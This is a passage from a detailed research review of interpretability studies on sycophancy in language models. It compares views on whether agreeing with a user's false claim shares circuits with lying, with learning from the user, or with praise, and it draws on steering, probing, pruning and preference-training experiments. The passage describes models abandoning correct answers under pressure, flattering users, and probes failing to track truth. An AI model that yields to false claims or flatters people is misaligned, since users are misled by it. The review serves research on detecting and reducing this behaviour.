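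Attention heads that select an answer can output a false one without any mechanism for deceit. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, gave models a misleading passage before a multiple-choice question and traced its effect to a few "decision heads". These heads copy whichever option they attend to, and the passage redirects their attention. In a Llama 3 model, restoring only the main decision head's attention pattern raised the probability of the right answer by 42 points, nearly as much as restoring its entire output (47 points). Such heads would probably appear in any comparison between tasks where the model's answer changes, including lying. But they can't fully explain Pandey's results, because the top shared heads in Gemma-2-2B attended to much the same tokens whether the user was right or wrong.

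Even a solid overlap between agreeing with a falsehood and instructed lying would not establish that agreement uses the same circuit as deception, because a model that asserts a falsehood on request is following instructions and arguably deceives nobody. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) treats lying on request and deceiving unprompted as separate settings, and reports that what detects deception can differ from what controls it.

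The best evidence for a true override is the suppression that Chen and colleagues inferred for "Are you sure?" prompts. Only 4 of the top 10 heads for these prompts are also among the top 10 opinion heads. Several of the others strongly encode the model's original, correct answer just before it gives a new one, although they may only be reading that answer from the model's earlier reply. The shared-circuit view would need the same heads to be active when a model lies, which Chen and colleagues did not test.

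## The view that sycophancy is bound up with learning from the user

Users who object to an answer are sometimes right, so a helpful model has to be able to change its answers in response to what they say. Some researchers think sycophancy is this same ability at work when the model treats a bare assertion as evidence. On their view, a model that agrees with a false claim has given the user's word too much weight, which is a failure of judgement and arguably not a lie. On the shared-circuit view, the model has detected the error and agrees anyway.

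If one capacity underlies both sycophancy and learning from the user, training a model to stand up to users could also make it ignore their corrections.

### Pressure and evidence in the same models

Ma, Zou and colleagues, in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured the two behaviours separately with a two-turn test. In the first turn, the model answers a question without any pressure. In the second, it receives either pressure ("I think the answer is", followed by a wrong answer, and then "Are you sure?") or evidence, in the form of a reference note that supports the right answer. They then calculated two rates:

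yielding rate = right answers that become wrong under pressure / all answers that were right at first

updating rate = wrong answers that become right after evidence / all answers that were wrong at first

If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and abandons 30 of those answers under pressure, its yielding rate is 50%. If it corrects 30 of its 40 wrong answers when given the notes, its updating rate is 75%. Ideally, the yielding rate would be low and the updating rate high.

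The questions came from four datasets: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), PopQA (facts about obscure people and places), EX-FEVER (claims to label true or false) and AQuA (algebra problems). The team also ran a version in which the user presented the same note as a personal claim. These are the averages across the datasets, before any intervention:

| Model | Yields to pressure | Updates on a reference note | Updates on the same note from the user |
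|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen3-8B's results are evidence against the strongest version of this view. The model yielded to pressure about a quarter as often as the Llama models but updated on evidence nearly as often. On AQuA, it yielded 3.9% of the time and updated 67.3% of the time, so a model can learn from evidence while rarely giving in to pressure.

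All four models also updated less when the note came from the user. One would expect the reverse if they changed their answers mainly to please people.

The results on EX-FEVER are harder to interpret because each question has only two possible answers. A model that switched its answer whenever it received a second message, whatever the message said, would score 100% on both rates. Three of the four models came fairly close, with yielding rates above 90% and updating rates of 80% to 87%. The test didn't include an irrelevant note, which would have helped to distinguish this kind of switching from updating.

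### Training against yielding

Ma and colleagues then trained the models with direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. One set of examples rewarded keeping a correct answer under pressure, another rewarded accepting evidence, and a third combined the two.

The clearest case of a trade-off is Llama-3.1 on EX-FEVER. Training it to resist pressure lowered its yielding rate by 32.9 points, but its updating rate also fell, by 53.7 points with the reference note and by 48.9 points when the user supplied the note. The trade-off also occurred in the other direction on AQuA, where training the same model to accept evidence raised its updating rate with the reference note by 15.0 points and its yielding rate by 11.7 points.

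On PopQA, however, training against pressure cut Llama-3.1's yielding by 41.9 points, while updating rose by about 10 points. Across all four models and four datasets, this training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases, and at least one of the two updating rates fell in 9 of those 12. Some of these falls were small. For example, with Llama-3.1 on TruthfulQA, one updating rate fell by 3.0 points and the other rose by 0.1.

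The other four cases are all from Qwen3, which yielded *more* on every dataset after training against yielding. This doesn't obviously follow from either a shared mechanism or a separate one. Perhaps Qwen3 just had little yielding to remove and the training disturbed something else.

Joint training reduced yielding and raised both updating rates in 9 of the 16 cases. With Llama-3.1 on PopQA, yielding fell by 46.9 points and the two updating rates rose by 13.5 and 20.1 points. Ma and colleagues emphasise the seven cases where joint training fell short, and they are right that the trade-off is common. But if a single internal switch controlled both behaviours, joint training should never have worked. The successes suggest that the models can learn to distinguish pressure from evidence, at least on the kinds of questions they trained on.

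### Shared neurons

To see why the trade-off occurs, the team looked for the neurons and attention heads behind each behaviour. Ordinary patching requires a separate run for every component, and these models have between 229,376 and 458,752 neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. It starts from the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one:

m = log (probability of right answer / probability of wrong answer)

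The researcher records how far each component's activation moves when the second message is added. A gradient, which one backward pass through the model provides for every component, gives the change in m per unit of movement. Multiplying the two gives the estimate:

effect of a component = average of (activation with message − activation without) × (change in m per unit of activation)

If pressure raises a neuron's activation by 0.8 and the gradient is −0.5, the neuron's estimated effect on m is −0.4, toward the wrong answer. The team ranked components by the absolute value of this effect, with separate lists for pressure and evidence.

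On TruthfulQA, the two top-50 lists shared 32 to 45 neurons, depending on the model, and 26 to 35 attention heads. Two random lists of neurons would share essentially none. The shared proportion was smaller in longer lists. With 5,000 neurons per list, it ranged from 26% to 80% across models and datasets, compared with 1% to 2% expected by chance.

Some of this overlap probably comes from mechanisms for choosing an answer, which may also explain part of the overlap that Pandey found. In three of the four models, the listed neurons were most common in the final layer, just before the output. PopQA should be less affected because it is the only dataset with free-form answers. It had the lowest overlap between the top-50 lists in all four models, from 38% in Qwen3 to 74% in Gemma. Even 38% is far above chance, so answer choice is unlikely to explain all of the overlap.

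The team also checked that the components affect behaviour. On PopQA, they copied the activations of the top 5,000 components from a run with the second message into a run without it. This reproduced 63% to 85% of the change in m, while copying random components had almost no effect. But this tests each list only against its own behaviour. A direct test of sharing would disable the components for yielding and then measure updating.

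### Two directions, or one for "a second message arrived"

The other internal evidence comes from comparing directions in the models' activations. For each behaviour, Ma and colleagues averaged the activations after the second message and subtracted the average without it. The cosine between the pressure direction and the evidence direction ranged from +0.40 to +0.84 across all models and datasets.

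These cosines are weaker evidence than they look, because both directions are measured against a run with no feedback. The run with feedback contains a longer conversation, the model's own earlier answer and an implied request to answer again, whether the user has offered evidence or only pressure. Let *s* be the shift in activation that any second message causes, *p* the part specific to pressure and *e* the part specific to evidence. Then

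pressure direction = s + p

evidence direction = s + e

Suppose *p* and *e* are equally long and that all three vectors are perpendicular, so pressure and evidence have nothing in common except the arrival of a message. The cosine is still

|s|² / (|s|² + |p|²)

This equals 0.6, a typical value in the study, if *s* is only about 22% longer than *p*. So the cosines are compatible with no sharing beyond the message itself. A neutral second message such as "Please answer again" would settle whether there is any further sharing, since subtracting the activations that follow it would remove most of *s*.

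Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, used messages of this kind, although to study answers rather than directions. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, of which it got 119 right and 81 wrong. The next message then varied:

| User's second message | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Says the answer seems wrong, without naming another | 12 | 71 |
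| States the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |

A second message that contains neither a challenge nor a proposed answer barely changes the model's answers. Attribution patching selects neurons that affect the answer, so the shared neurons are unlikely to be mere detectors of a second message. The directions could still reflect the presence of a second message, because they include everything that differs between the two runs, whether or not it affects the answer.

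The table also shows that the model accepted the right answer from a user who gave no reasons, which makes it unclear what "updating" means in these experiments. In a further test on four models, Tran took errors that remained after the model was asked to answer again and showed it one sentence from a relevant document. The models corrected 67% to 76% of the errors when the sentence contained the answer, and 2% to 12% when shown the best sentence without it.

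Many of the notes in the two-turn test also contain the answer. For example, one question asks which state has Magdeburg as its capital, and the note for it mentions Saxony-Anhalt. In such cases, pressure and evidence both supply an answer, so the overlap between them could be a tendency to adopt whatever answer is in the latest message. A useful assistant needs this skill, but it is narrower than weighing evidence.

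Sycophancy seems to involve more than copying words. Chen and colleagues had a user describe an answer without naming it, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen. Eight of the ten most important early attention heads were the same as when the user gave the answer's letter.

### Removing the overlap

Ma and colleagues also tried to separate the behaviours by orthogonalising the steering vectors, removing each direction's projection onto the other. They tested 36 settings on TruthfulQA, varying the model, the part of the model they steered and the goal. They counted a setting as selective if yielding did not rise and both updating rates improved. The number of selective settings rose from 5 to 10 with the orthogonalised vectors.

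The improvement is fragile. The test set has only 120 questions, so one question changes an updating rate by just over one point, and in six of the ten selective settings each updating rate improved by exactly that much. Results also varied by model. Llama-3.2 went from no selective settings to three, but Llama-3.1 went from two to one. Gemma's best result, in which yielding fell by 10.3 points and the updating rates rose by 6.2 and 9.9, used the original vector without orthogonalisation.

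There is also a reason to doubt that projection isolates the right thing. In the example above with a cosine of 0.6, the orthogonalised pressure direction is

(s + p) − 0.6 (s + e) = 0.4s + p − 0.6e

The projection leaves 40% of the shared shift in place and adds a negative amount of the evidence direction. Subtracting the resulting vector to reduce yielding would therefore also push the model toward its response to evidence. Any gain in updating might come from that push rather than from a better ability to tell evidence from pressure.

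### Claims from users, textbooks and tools

Two months later, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) ran the missing test of shared components. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, they argue that sycophancy about facts is one case of a general process by which models revise their answers using whatever is in the prompt. They first tested the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, then added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right, changing only who made the claim.

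Models followed a claim more often when it came from an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool than when it came from the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly adopted the source's. But an unsupported claim from the user influenced models more than the same claim from an unnamed third party.

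Shapira and colleagues also tested whether models agree with users to please them. They told each model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would, and that accuracy alone determined its score. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both conditions. Separate checks showed that the models understood who would see the answer and could act on that knowledge when it mattered.

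This is good evidence against deliberate flattery, but it doesn't rule out a habit of agreement that the models learned in training because raters liked it, since a habit can persist even when no one is observing them.

Models that resisted users more also tended to resist credible sources more. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a credible source's answer 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. The proposed answer was correct in half of these questions, so Opus 5 rejected useful corrections as well as bad advice. Prompting models to be less sycophantic also made them follow credible sources less.

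To look for a shared mechanism, the researchers turned to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and searched for individual weights that support sycophancy. They collected 512 sycophantic responses from each model and scored every weight *w* by

−w × (change in loss per unit of w)

Loss is higher when the model assigns a response a lower probability, so this score estimates how much less likely the sycophantic responses would become if *w* were zero. The team excluded weights that mattered for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights among the rest to zero, or about one weight in ten million.

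Llama gave in to unsupported claims or doubts on 57.4% of new questions before the change and 37.5% after it. For Qwen, the rate fell from 51.3% to 29.4%. Zeroing random weights of similar size and location had almost no effect, and general abilities mostly survived. Nothing in the selection involved experts, textbooks or correct claims, yet the models also became less responsive to these. The table gives the average shift toward the claimed answer, measured in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p):

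| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, pruning reduced the useful response by 53% and the sycophantic one by only 35%. The result was better in Qwen, where the useful response fell by 25% and the sycophantic one by 42%. The pruned models could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from a few examples, so they hadn't lost their general ability to use information in the prompt.

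The team then repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources. About a third of the 1,000 weights selected were the same as before. Repeating the sycophancy search with different examples gives 70% to 85% agreement, so the two behaviours share roughly two fifths to a half of what the method can reliably find. This overlap is substantial, but the method still links many weights to only one of the behaviours.

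This experiment is the best evidence for the view because it intervenes on one behaviour and measures the other. It has three main limits:

- **The evidence is only a claim of authority.** "A standard authoritative textbook states that the answer is B" gives the model nothing to reason about. As in the two-turn test, the shared part may be the uptake of a proposed answer.
- **The search did not try to spare updating.** The researchers deliberately left updating out of the behaviours they protected. The result shows that a search for sycophancy finds weights that updating also needs, but a search that protected updating might find others.
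- **The effect covers facts only.** Zeroing the weights did not consistently reduce excessive praise for a user's work or validation of a user's personal views. The scoring method also treats weights one at a time, so it can miss weights that matter only in combination.

### Whether the model's estimate of the truth changes

The shared-circuit view and the updating view imply different internal states when a model agrees with a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia. On the shared-circuit view, the model overrides an error signal, so its internal estimate should stay the same and a truth probe should still score the claim as false. On the updating view, the model revises its estimate based on the user's word, so the probe's score for Sydney should rise and its score for Canberra should fall.

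A change of this kind is possible. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that after researchers implant a false claim through a prompt or training on synthetic documents, truth probes can classify that claim as true and the original fact as false.

It can also happen gradually. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed conversations to Gemma 3 27B in which an AI comes to claim consciousness or divine powers. They tracked a probe trained to separate factual from non-factual answers. The probe stayed accurate on basic science, but its scores reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation. A probe that passes a check on general facts could therefore still fail on the claim the user is disputing.

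Yet a reversed probe score doesn't prove that the model's estimate of what is true has changed. When Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give opposite answers, the scores of a simple factuality probe also reversed, though the model's estimate of the facts presumably had not. The probe may have learned to detect the answer the situation called for, which is normally the true one.

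*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that this ambiguity affects any probe trained only on examples where the model is expected to answer truthfully. The true answer and the expected answer are always identical in those examples, so the data can't determine which one the probe tracks. If a later task calls for false answers to yes-or-no questions, the two become opposites, and the probe's AUROCs for them must add up to 1. For example, an AUROC of 0.1 for truth means an AUROC of 0.9 for the expected answer. The truth could still be read from the activations in cases where the original probe had reversed. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) adds that truth probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is.

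The results on sycophancy seem to depend on the kind of pressure. When the user states an opinion, much of the evidence suggests that the model's estimate of the right answer changes. Chen and colleagues trained probes on the heads that retrieve answers in Llama-3.1-8B. These heads strongly encoded the right answer when the prompt contained no opinion, but strongly encoded the user's answer when it did. This fits the earlier finding by Wang and colleagues that models form no strong preference for the right answer once the user has given an opinion.

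The error signal that Pandey found in twelve models is evidence against this view, but Pandey averaged it over all prompts in which the user was mistaken. Gemma-2-2B went on to disagree with the user in 72% of those prompts, so the average is weak evidence about the cases where it agreed.

When the user objects without naming an answer, the model appears to retain its original answer, since several of the heads active at that point still encode it. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) finds something similar in models that reason before answering. Where the written reasoning stayed correct under pressure but the final answer did not, the correct option still ranked first in 84% of cases just before the model answered. This sample is biased towards retention because it includes only cases where the reasoning stayed correct. The ranking also comes from the model's output probabilities,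 not a truth probe.

Tran's experiment comes closest to testing both predictions on the same answers. Tran trained a probe to predict from Qwen2.5-7B's activations whether the model's first answers were correct, then kept the probe fixed. After users argued for wrong answers, the probe's AUROC on questions outside its training set fell from 0.85 to 0.65. This drop may not reflect a loss of the truth signal, because the probe's scores also rose on wrong answers that the model merely repeated when asked again, by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tran concludes that in this model the probe tracks which answer the model is sticking to, rather than truth. The same pattern held in Llama-3-8B but not in four other models.

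Tran also asked Qwen2.5-7B directly whether each of its answers was true. The probability it gave to an answer being true separated right from wrong answers as well after the persuasion (AUROC 0.86) as before (0.85). When the model had abandoned a right answer for the user's wrong one, this probability dropped by 0.85 on average, so the model had adopted an answer it would reject if asked to check it.

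The model can work out the correct answer afresh when asked a separate question, so this result doesn't show that the correct estimate was active when the model agreed with the user. But it suggests that both accounts could be partly right, because a user's opinion can change which answer the model retrieves without destroying its ability to identify that answer as false.

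## The view that honesty and agreement are represented separately

Some researchers expect that developers can change how a model responds to false claims without changing anything else. If the model represents agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one and praising the user along separate directions, a developer can weaken one and leave the others alone. The shared-circuit view and the updating view both predict that such a change would have side effects.

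Vennemeyer and colleagues have made the fullest case for this, first in 2025 and later in a revised version of the same paper.

### Crossing agreement with correctness

Steering studies usually compare answers that match the user's view with answers that don't. A vector from that comparison can't distinguish giving in to a mistaken user from agreeing with a user who is right. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore vary the correctness of the claim and the model's agreement independently:

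| | Model agrees | Model disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| User says 18 − 12 is 5 | Sycophantic agreement (answers 5) | Correct disagreement (answers 6) |
| User says 18 − 12 is 6 | Genuine agreement (answers 6) | Incorrect disagreement (answers 5) |

A reply in any of these cells can also include a compliment, a neutral remark or a negated compliment such as "You are not exceptional". In the praise examples, the user claims to be a mathematics professor at Caltech, so calling them brilliant is excessive even when they correctly subtract 12 from 18. The team can therefore count all praise as sycophantic without deciding when a compliment is deserved.

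The items are nearly 40,000 simple statements from nine datasets. One dataset contains sums, two place cities in countries, two translate Spanish words, two compare quantities, and two contain general claims, one of them counterfactual. The city and translation datasets each have a negated version. The false statement "Paris is not in France" contains the same word pair as the true statement "Paris is in France", so a direction that only tracked familiar word pairs would misclassify it.

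The team uses the model's answers to the neutral question to decide what it knows. In the revised version, the right answer must be at least 2.7 times as probable as the best alternative, and at least 80% of 50 sampled answers must be right. The original version also required low overall uncertainty and stable answers across paraphrases.

The team built the replies from templates and read the activation at the marker that ends each reply. In Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROC at this position was 0.97 on arithmetic and 1.00 on common claims, but two tokens earlier it was 0.68 and 0.56. The directions therefore seem to represent agreement in a finished reply, and may have less to do with the decision to agree.

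### Where the directions diverge

Vennemeyer and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour at every layer. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement have a cosine of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. The cosine drops to about 0.07 by layer 25, and the directions partly realign in later layers. The praise direction's cosine with each of them stays below 0.2 at every layer.

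Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same broad pattern. In the early layers of Llama-3.3-70B, a classifier identified nearly every disagreeing reply but distinguished sycophantic from genuine agreement with 53% accuracy, barely better than guessing. In the late layers, that accuracy was 93%.

The team also deleted each behaviour's directions from the activations and checked whether the other behaviours were still detectable. The others remained detectable, at least in later layers, while detection of the deleted behaviour fell to chance. That drop was almost inevitable, because the detector takes the dot product of the activation with a direction that has just been removed from it. Deleting a direction should also have little effect on detection along nearly perpendicular directions, so the test adds little evidence beyond the cosines.

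Comparing single directions can also miss what behaviours share, because behaviours that are distinct overall can still have a large part in common. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compares three modes of sycophancy, representing each as a 50-dimensional subspace. The modes share their leading directions, which account for about 40% of the change from the model's baseline, and differ in the rest. Depending on the pair, 8 to 17 of the 50 dimensions nearly coincide.

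### Steering one behaviour at a time

The steering results carry more weight than the cosines, because they concern what the model does. Vennemeyer and colleagues added each direction to the residual stream and measured all three behaviours. For praise, they had the model complete the phrase "you are" with an adjective, which a separate classifier rated as positive, neutral or negative. The table gives the average selectivity, the ratio of the intended change to the largest side effect:

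| Behaviour steered | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 23.1 | 26.3 | 6.8 |
| Genuine agreement | 17.2 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Praise | 22.4 | 11.5 | 36.8 |

Even at the lowest of these ratios, side effects were roughly 15% of the intended change. Steering in Qwen3-30B also stayed selective when the team first removed the other two behaviours' directions from the steering vector. They did not steer the two other models, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.3-70B.

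Vennemeyer and colleagues argue that cruder vectors such as Panickssery's can reduce "sycophancy" as a whole even if the behaviours do not share a mechanism. They cite Nora Belrose's 2023 result that a difference-in-means vector overlaps with every direction that could linearly encode the concept, even if the labels mix several behaviours. A crude vector can therefore move several behaviours at once.

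The team also tested less tidy data, using SYCON-Bench, where users keep up the pressure over several turns, and 2,451 prompts based on TruthfulQA. In one of the TruthfulQA prompts, a user asks what is underneath Denver Airport and tentatively suggests a secret military base. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its replies to these prompts. Subtracting the sycophantic-agreement direction lowered this rate by 4.5 percentage points and genuine agreement by only 0.2. Adding the direction raised agreement with misinformation by 2.9 points and genuine agreement by 0.1.

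The paper reports a selectivity of 25.7 here, but that figure isn't comparable with those in the table. The paper's own definition counts any side effect smaller than one point as one point, which would give a selectivity of about 4. Genuine agreement also started at only about 6% of replies, so it had little room to fall. Relative to their starting rates, sycophantic agreement fell by 9% and genuine agreement by 3%, which is still selective but much less so than 25.7 suggests.

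### Readable everywhere, steerable from a few heads

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied a different stand-in, yielding to a user who objects without giving evidence. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, then replied that the answer didn't seem right and asked whether the model was sure. Gemma abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers and Llama 51.7%.

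The team trained probes to tell dialogues where the model gave in from dialogues where it held firm. In Gemma, the probes reached an accuracy of 99.6% on the residual stream and 97.3% on the output of the MLPs. Among the attention heads, only a small group in the middle layers gave high accuracy. The team then used the probes' weights as steering directions and measured how often each model abandoned a right answer:

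| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction in residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Probe direction in MLPs | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction in attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |

Only steering the attention heads clearly worked. In Llama, steering the residual stream along the probe direction worked no better than steering the heads along a random direction, even though a probe could easily detect yielding in the residual stream.

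The evidence is much stronger for Llama than for Gemma. The percentages match a test set of 164 questions, on which Gemma abandoned 35 of 86 right answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Llama abandoned 44 of 85 without steering and 21 of 84 with it, which is hard to dismiss as chance. The reported accuracies also imply that Llama corrected 18 of its 80 wrong answers with steering and 20 of 79 without it, so steering doesn't seem to have simply made the model less likely to change its answers.

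Genadi and colleagues suggest that attention heads are a better target for steering because they carry information from one token to another. The heads with the most accurate probes attend mainly to the user's objection and the model's own apology, while those with the least accurate probes attend more evenly to the whole dialogue. Steering the first group could stop the objection from affecting the answer. Whole layers are a less precise target. When the team steered four of Llama's MLP layers at once, accuracy on first answers fell from 51.8% to 41.5%, and steering several layers sometimes produced gibberish.

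However, the type of steering vector may matter as much as where it is applied. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered the residual stream successfully with differences in means, whereas Genadi and colleagues used the weights of trained classifiers. A classifier only has to separate the two sets of examples, so it can rely on features that accompany giving in without causing it. The examples here include the model's second reply, which often opens with an apology when the model gives in. A probe that detected these apologies would be very accurate but might well be useless for steering.

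A probe must read the activations before the reply if it is to predict yielding rather than recognise it. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, probed the residual streams of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B at that point. In a pilot with Qwen, a difference-in-means direction appeared to separate the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.81. But the pilot had only 52 examples, from 13 questions, and with 1,536 entries per activation, some direction can separate almost any labelling of so few examples. The AUROC was 0.53 on questions not used to compute the direction.

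With more data, the best AUROC was 0.58 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama. The same procedure reached an AUROC of 1.00 when detecting whether the user had objected, so it could find a direction when there was one. Aamir and Bin Adil didn't examine attention heads or larger models, so either could still contain a signal. But their result is a good reason to distrust a "sycophancy direction" that researchers tested only on the questions they used to find it.

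### Yielding compared with untruthfulness

Genadi and colleagues also compared yielding with truthfulness directly. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues had found a "truthful" direction in attention heads using single questions with no pushback. Steering Gemma toward truthfulness made its first and second answers more accurate but hardly changed how often it abandoned correct ones. Steering it against yielding made it abandon correct answers less often but had little effect on first-answer accuracy. These different effects suggest that yielding is not just a form of untruthfulness.

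Within attention heads, the truthful and yielding directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.22. The sets of the 32 most informative heads for each direction overlapped by about a third. The team describes the two mechanisms as "partially overlapping yet largely separable", which fits the numbers reasonably well.

There is some overlap, though. Two random lists of 32 from Gemma-3-4B's 272 attention heads would share about 4 heads, and these two lists share about 10. Each head's output has 256 entries, and the cosine between two random vectors of that length rarely goes beyond ±0.12, so the average cosine of −0.22 suggests a weak but real opposition between yielding and truth. By the earlier formula, removing an overlap of this size from the yielding direction would reduce that direction's effect by only about 5%.

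### Agreement and truth in the same contrast

Comparing the two kinds of agreement has a more basic problem. In sycophantic agreement the model agrees with a false claim, and in genuine agreement with a true one, so its own answer is also false in the first case and true in the second. A direction that separates the two kinds could therefore be partly or entirely a truth direction.

A little algebra makes the problem clearer. Let *a* be the average of the two directions and *t* half the difference between them. Then

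sycophantic agreement = a − t

genuine agreement = a + t

One can write any two vectors this way. Here, *a* is what the two kinds of agreement have in common, and *t* is what changes when the claim is true instead of false. The cosine between the two directions is

(|a|² − |t|²) / (|a − t| × |a + t|)

The dot product of the sycophantic direction, *a* − *t*, and the genuine one, *a* + *t*, is zero whenever *a* and *t* are equally long, whatever the angle between them. For example, if *a* is (1, 0) and *t* is (0.6, 0.8), the cosine between them is 0.6, but the sycophantic direction (0.4, −0.8) and the genuine direction (1.6, 0.8) are perpendicular.

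The cosine of 0.07 in Qwen3-30B means that by layer 25 the activations reflect the claim's correctness about as strongly as they reflect agreement. It doesn't show that sycophancy has its own mechanism, or whether agreement is independent of truth. The cosine between *a* and *t* would be far more informative on the second question, and anyone with the two original vectors could calculate it.

Selective steering doesn't show that a model has a separate direction for sycophancy either. The model might have only a general direction for agreement, a, and another for truth, t. Adding a − t would push it toward agreement and away from truth. Both pushes favour agreeing when the user's claim is false, but they work against each other and may roughly cancel when it is true. Steering could therefore be highly selective even if the model has no direction for sycophancy as such.

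A neutral question could distinguish these explanations, because it gives the model nobody to agree with. If *t* is a general truth direction that affects answers, steering along a − t should change accuracy on neutral questions too. The first answers in the experiment by Genadi and colleagues provide a similar test for yielding. Out of 164 first answers, steering changed the number correct from 86 to 90 in Gemma and from 85 to 84 in Llama. A general push toward truth is therefore unlikely to explain why yielding fell by half in Llama.

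How much a sycophancy direction overlaps with a truth direction probably depends on the examples used to compute it. In six models, Pandey's "user is wrong" direction had a cosine of 0.44 to 0.73 with a truth direction computed from true and false statements. Some of that similarity is generic, since the 95th percentile of the cosines with shuffled labels was between 0.30 and 0.50. In Genadi and colleagues' yielding examples, the user is always wrong to object, so the user's correctness stays constant, and they find much less overlap with truth. The comparison is rough because the models and truth directions differ, but it suggests that some of the apparent link between sycophancy and truth comes from whether the user is right.

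Opinions provide another check, because many of them are neither true nor false. In Gemma-3-12B, Baez and colleagues found a cosine of 0.84 between the direction for giving in on facts and the direction for giving in on opinions. At most 29% of the fact direction's squared length can therefore be specific to facts, including anything that represents truth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, so the fact direction could largely represent truth. Both directions come from finished replies, however, so the high cosine in Gemma might partly reflect similar wording when the model gives in.

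The same confound appears in recent work on monitoring. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built a sycophancy dataset of more than a million examples in which a user states a claim and the assistant always agrees. The label depends only on whether the claim is false, so a probe could score perfectly by classifying the claim and ignoring the assistant's reply. This matters little for their purpose of predicting a probe's error from model size and the number of labels. But a high score on this dataset would not show that a probe can distinguish sycophancy from falsehood.

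The confound does less damage to the broader claim that honesty and agreement are separate. If *a* and *t* were perpendicular, agreement and truth would be represented separately, and sycophantic agreement would be one combination of the two. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) reports a compatible result in Llama-3-8B, where sycophantic and factual agreement occupy distinct subspaces but a single agree-versus-disagree vector affects both.

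### Familiar facts and fixed phrasing

The knowledge filter is necessary to define sycophantic agreement, but it also makes the two kinds of agreement easier to separate. When a model is sure that 18 − 12 is 6, its activations can easily reflect that 5 is wrong, but an unsure model may have no error signal, so agreeing with a false claim could look just like agreeing with a true one. The TruthfulQA prompts did not go through this filter, which may be one reason steering had so little effect on them.

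The replies are also simpler than real ones. Because the team writes them from templates, a "sycophantic" reply may be one the model would never have given. The model's activation at the end of such a reply could then reflect an error in the text, much as it would if someone else had written it. Baez and colleagues avoided this by having the models generate the replies and labelling them afterwards, but this gave them less control over what else differed between the two sets.

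The wording of a user's claim also affects how sycophantic a model is. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 21 ways of framing a claim on 14 models and 42,000 questions. The models responded most to how confidently the user stated an opinion, whom the user attributed it to, and whether the user presented it as a view they shared with the model. Social pressure and claims of expertise made little difference. A direction computed from one phrasing, such as "I believe", covers only a small part of this variation.

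However, phrasing may change the strength of the effect more than the mechanism. Chen and colleagues found that 8 of the 10 most important early attention heads for carrying a user's opinion were the same in multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Eight of the 10 also matched when the user proposed the wrong answer only after the model had given the right one. So if Vennemeyer and colleagues' directions fail on ordinary conversations, fixed phrasing is probably not the main reason, at least when the user names an answer.

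Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how their directions relate to honesty and deception, and their data are unlikely to settle it. The filter keeps only items that the model answers correctly when asked neutrally, so by that standard a reply in the data is honest exactly when it is true. Separating honesty from truth would require items on which the model is confidently wrong.

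## The view that overlap depends on the domain, the model and the training

The first three views are about language models in general. A fourth view is that no general description exists, because how much sycophancy overlaps with other falsehoods depends on the subject, the model and its post-training. If so, results that seem contradictory could all be correct for the settings tested.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed a version of this view for truth in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (February 2026). They argue that a model contains many truth directions. Some separate true from false on every subject, some on a group of related subjects, and some on only one. A probe trained on one subject usually picks up a mixture of these. If it fails on another subject, the model may still have a general direction that the probe missed.

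### Ten kinds of truth and lying

The team used ten datasets, three of them from earlier work on deception:

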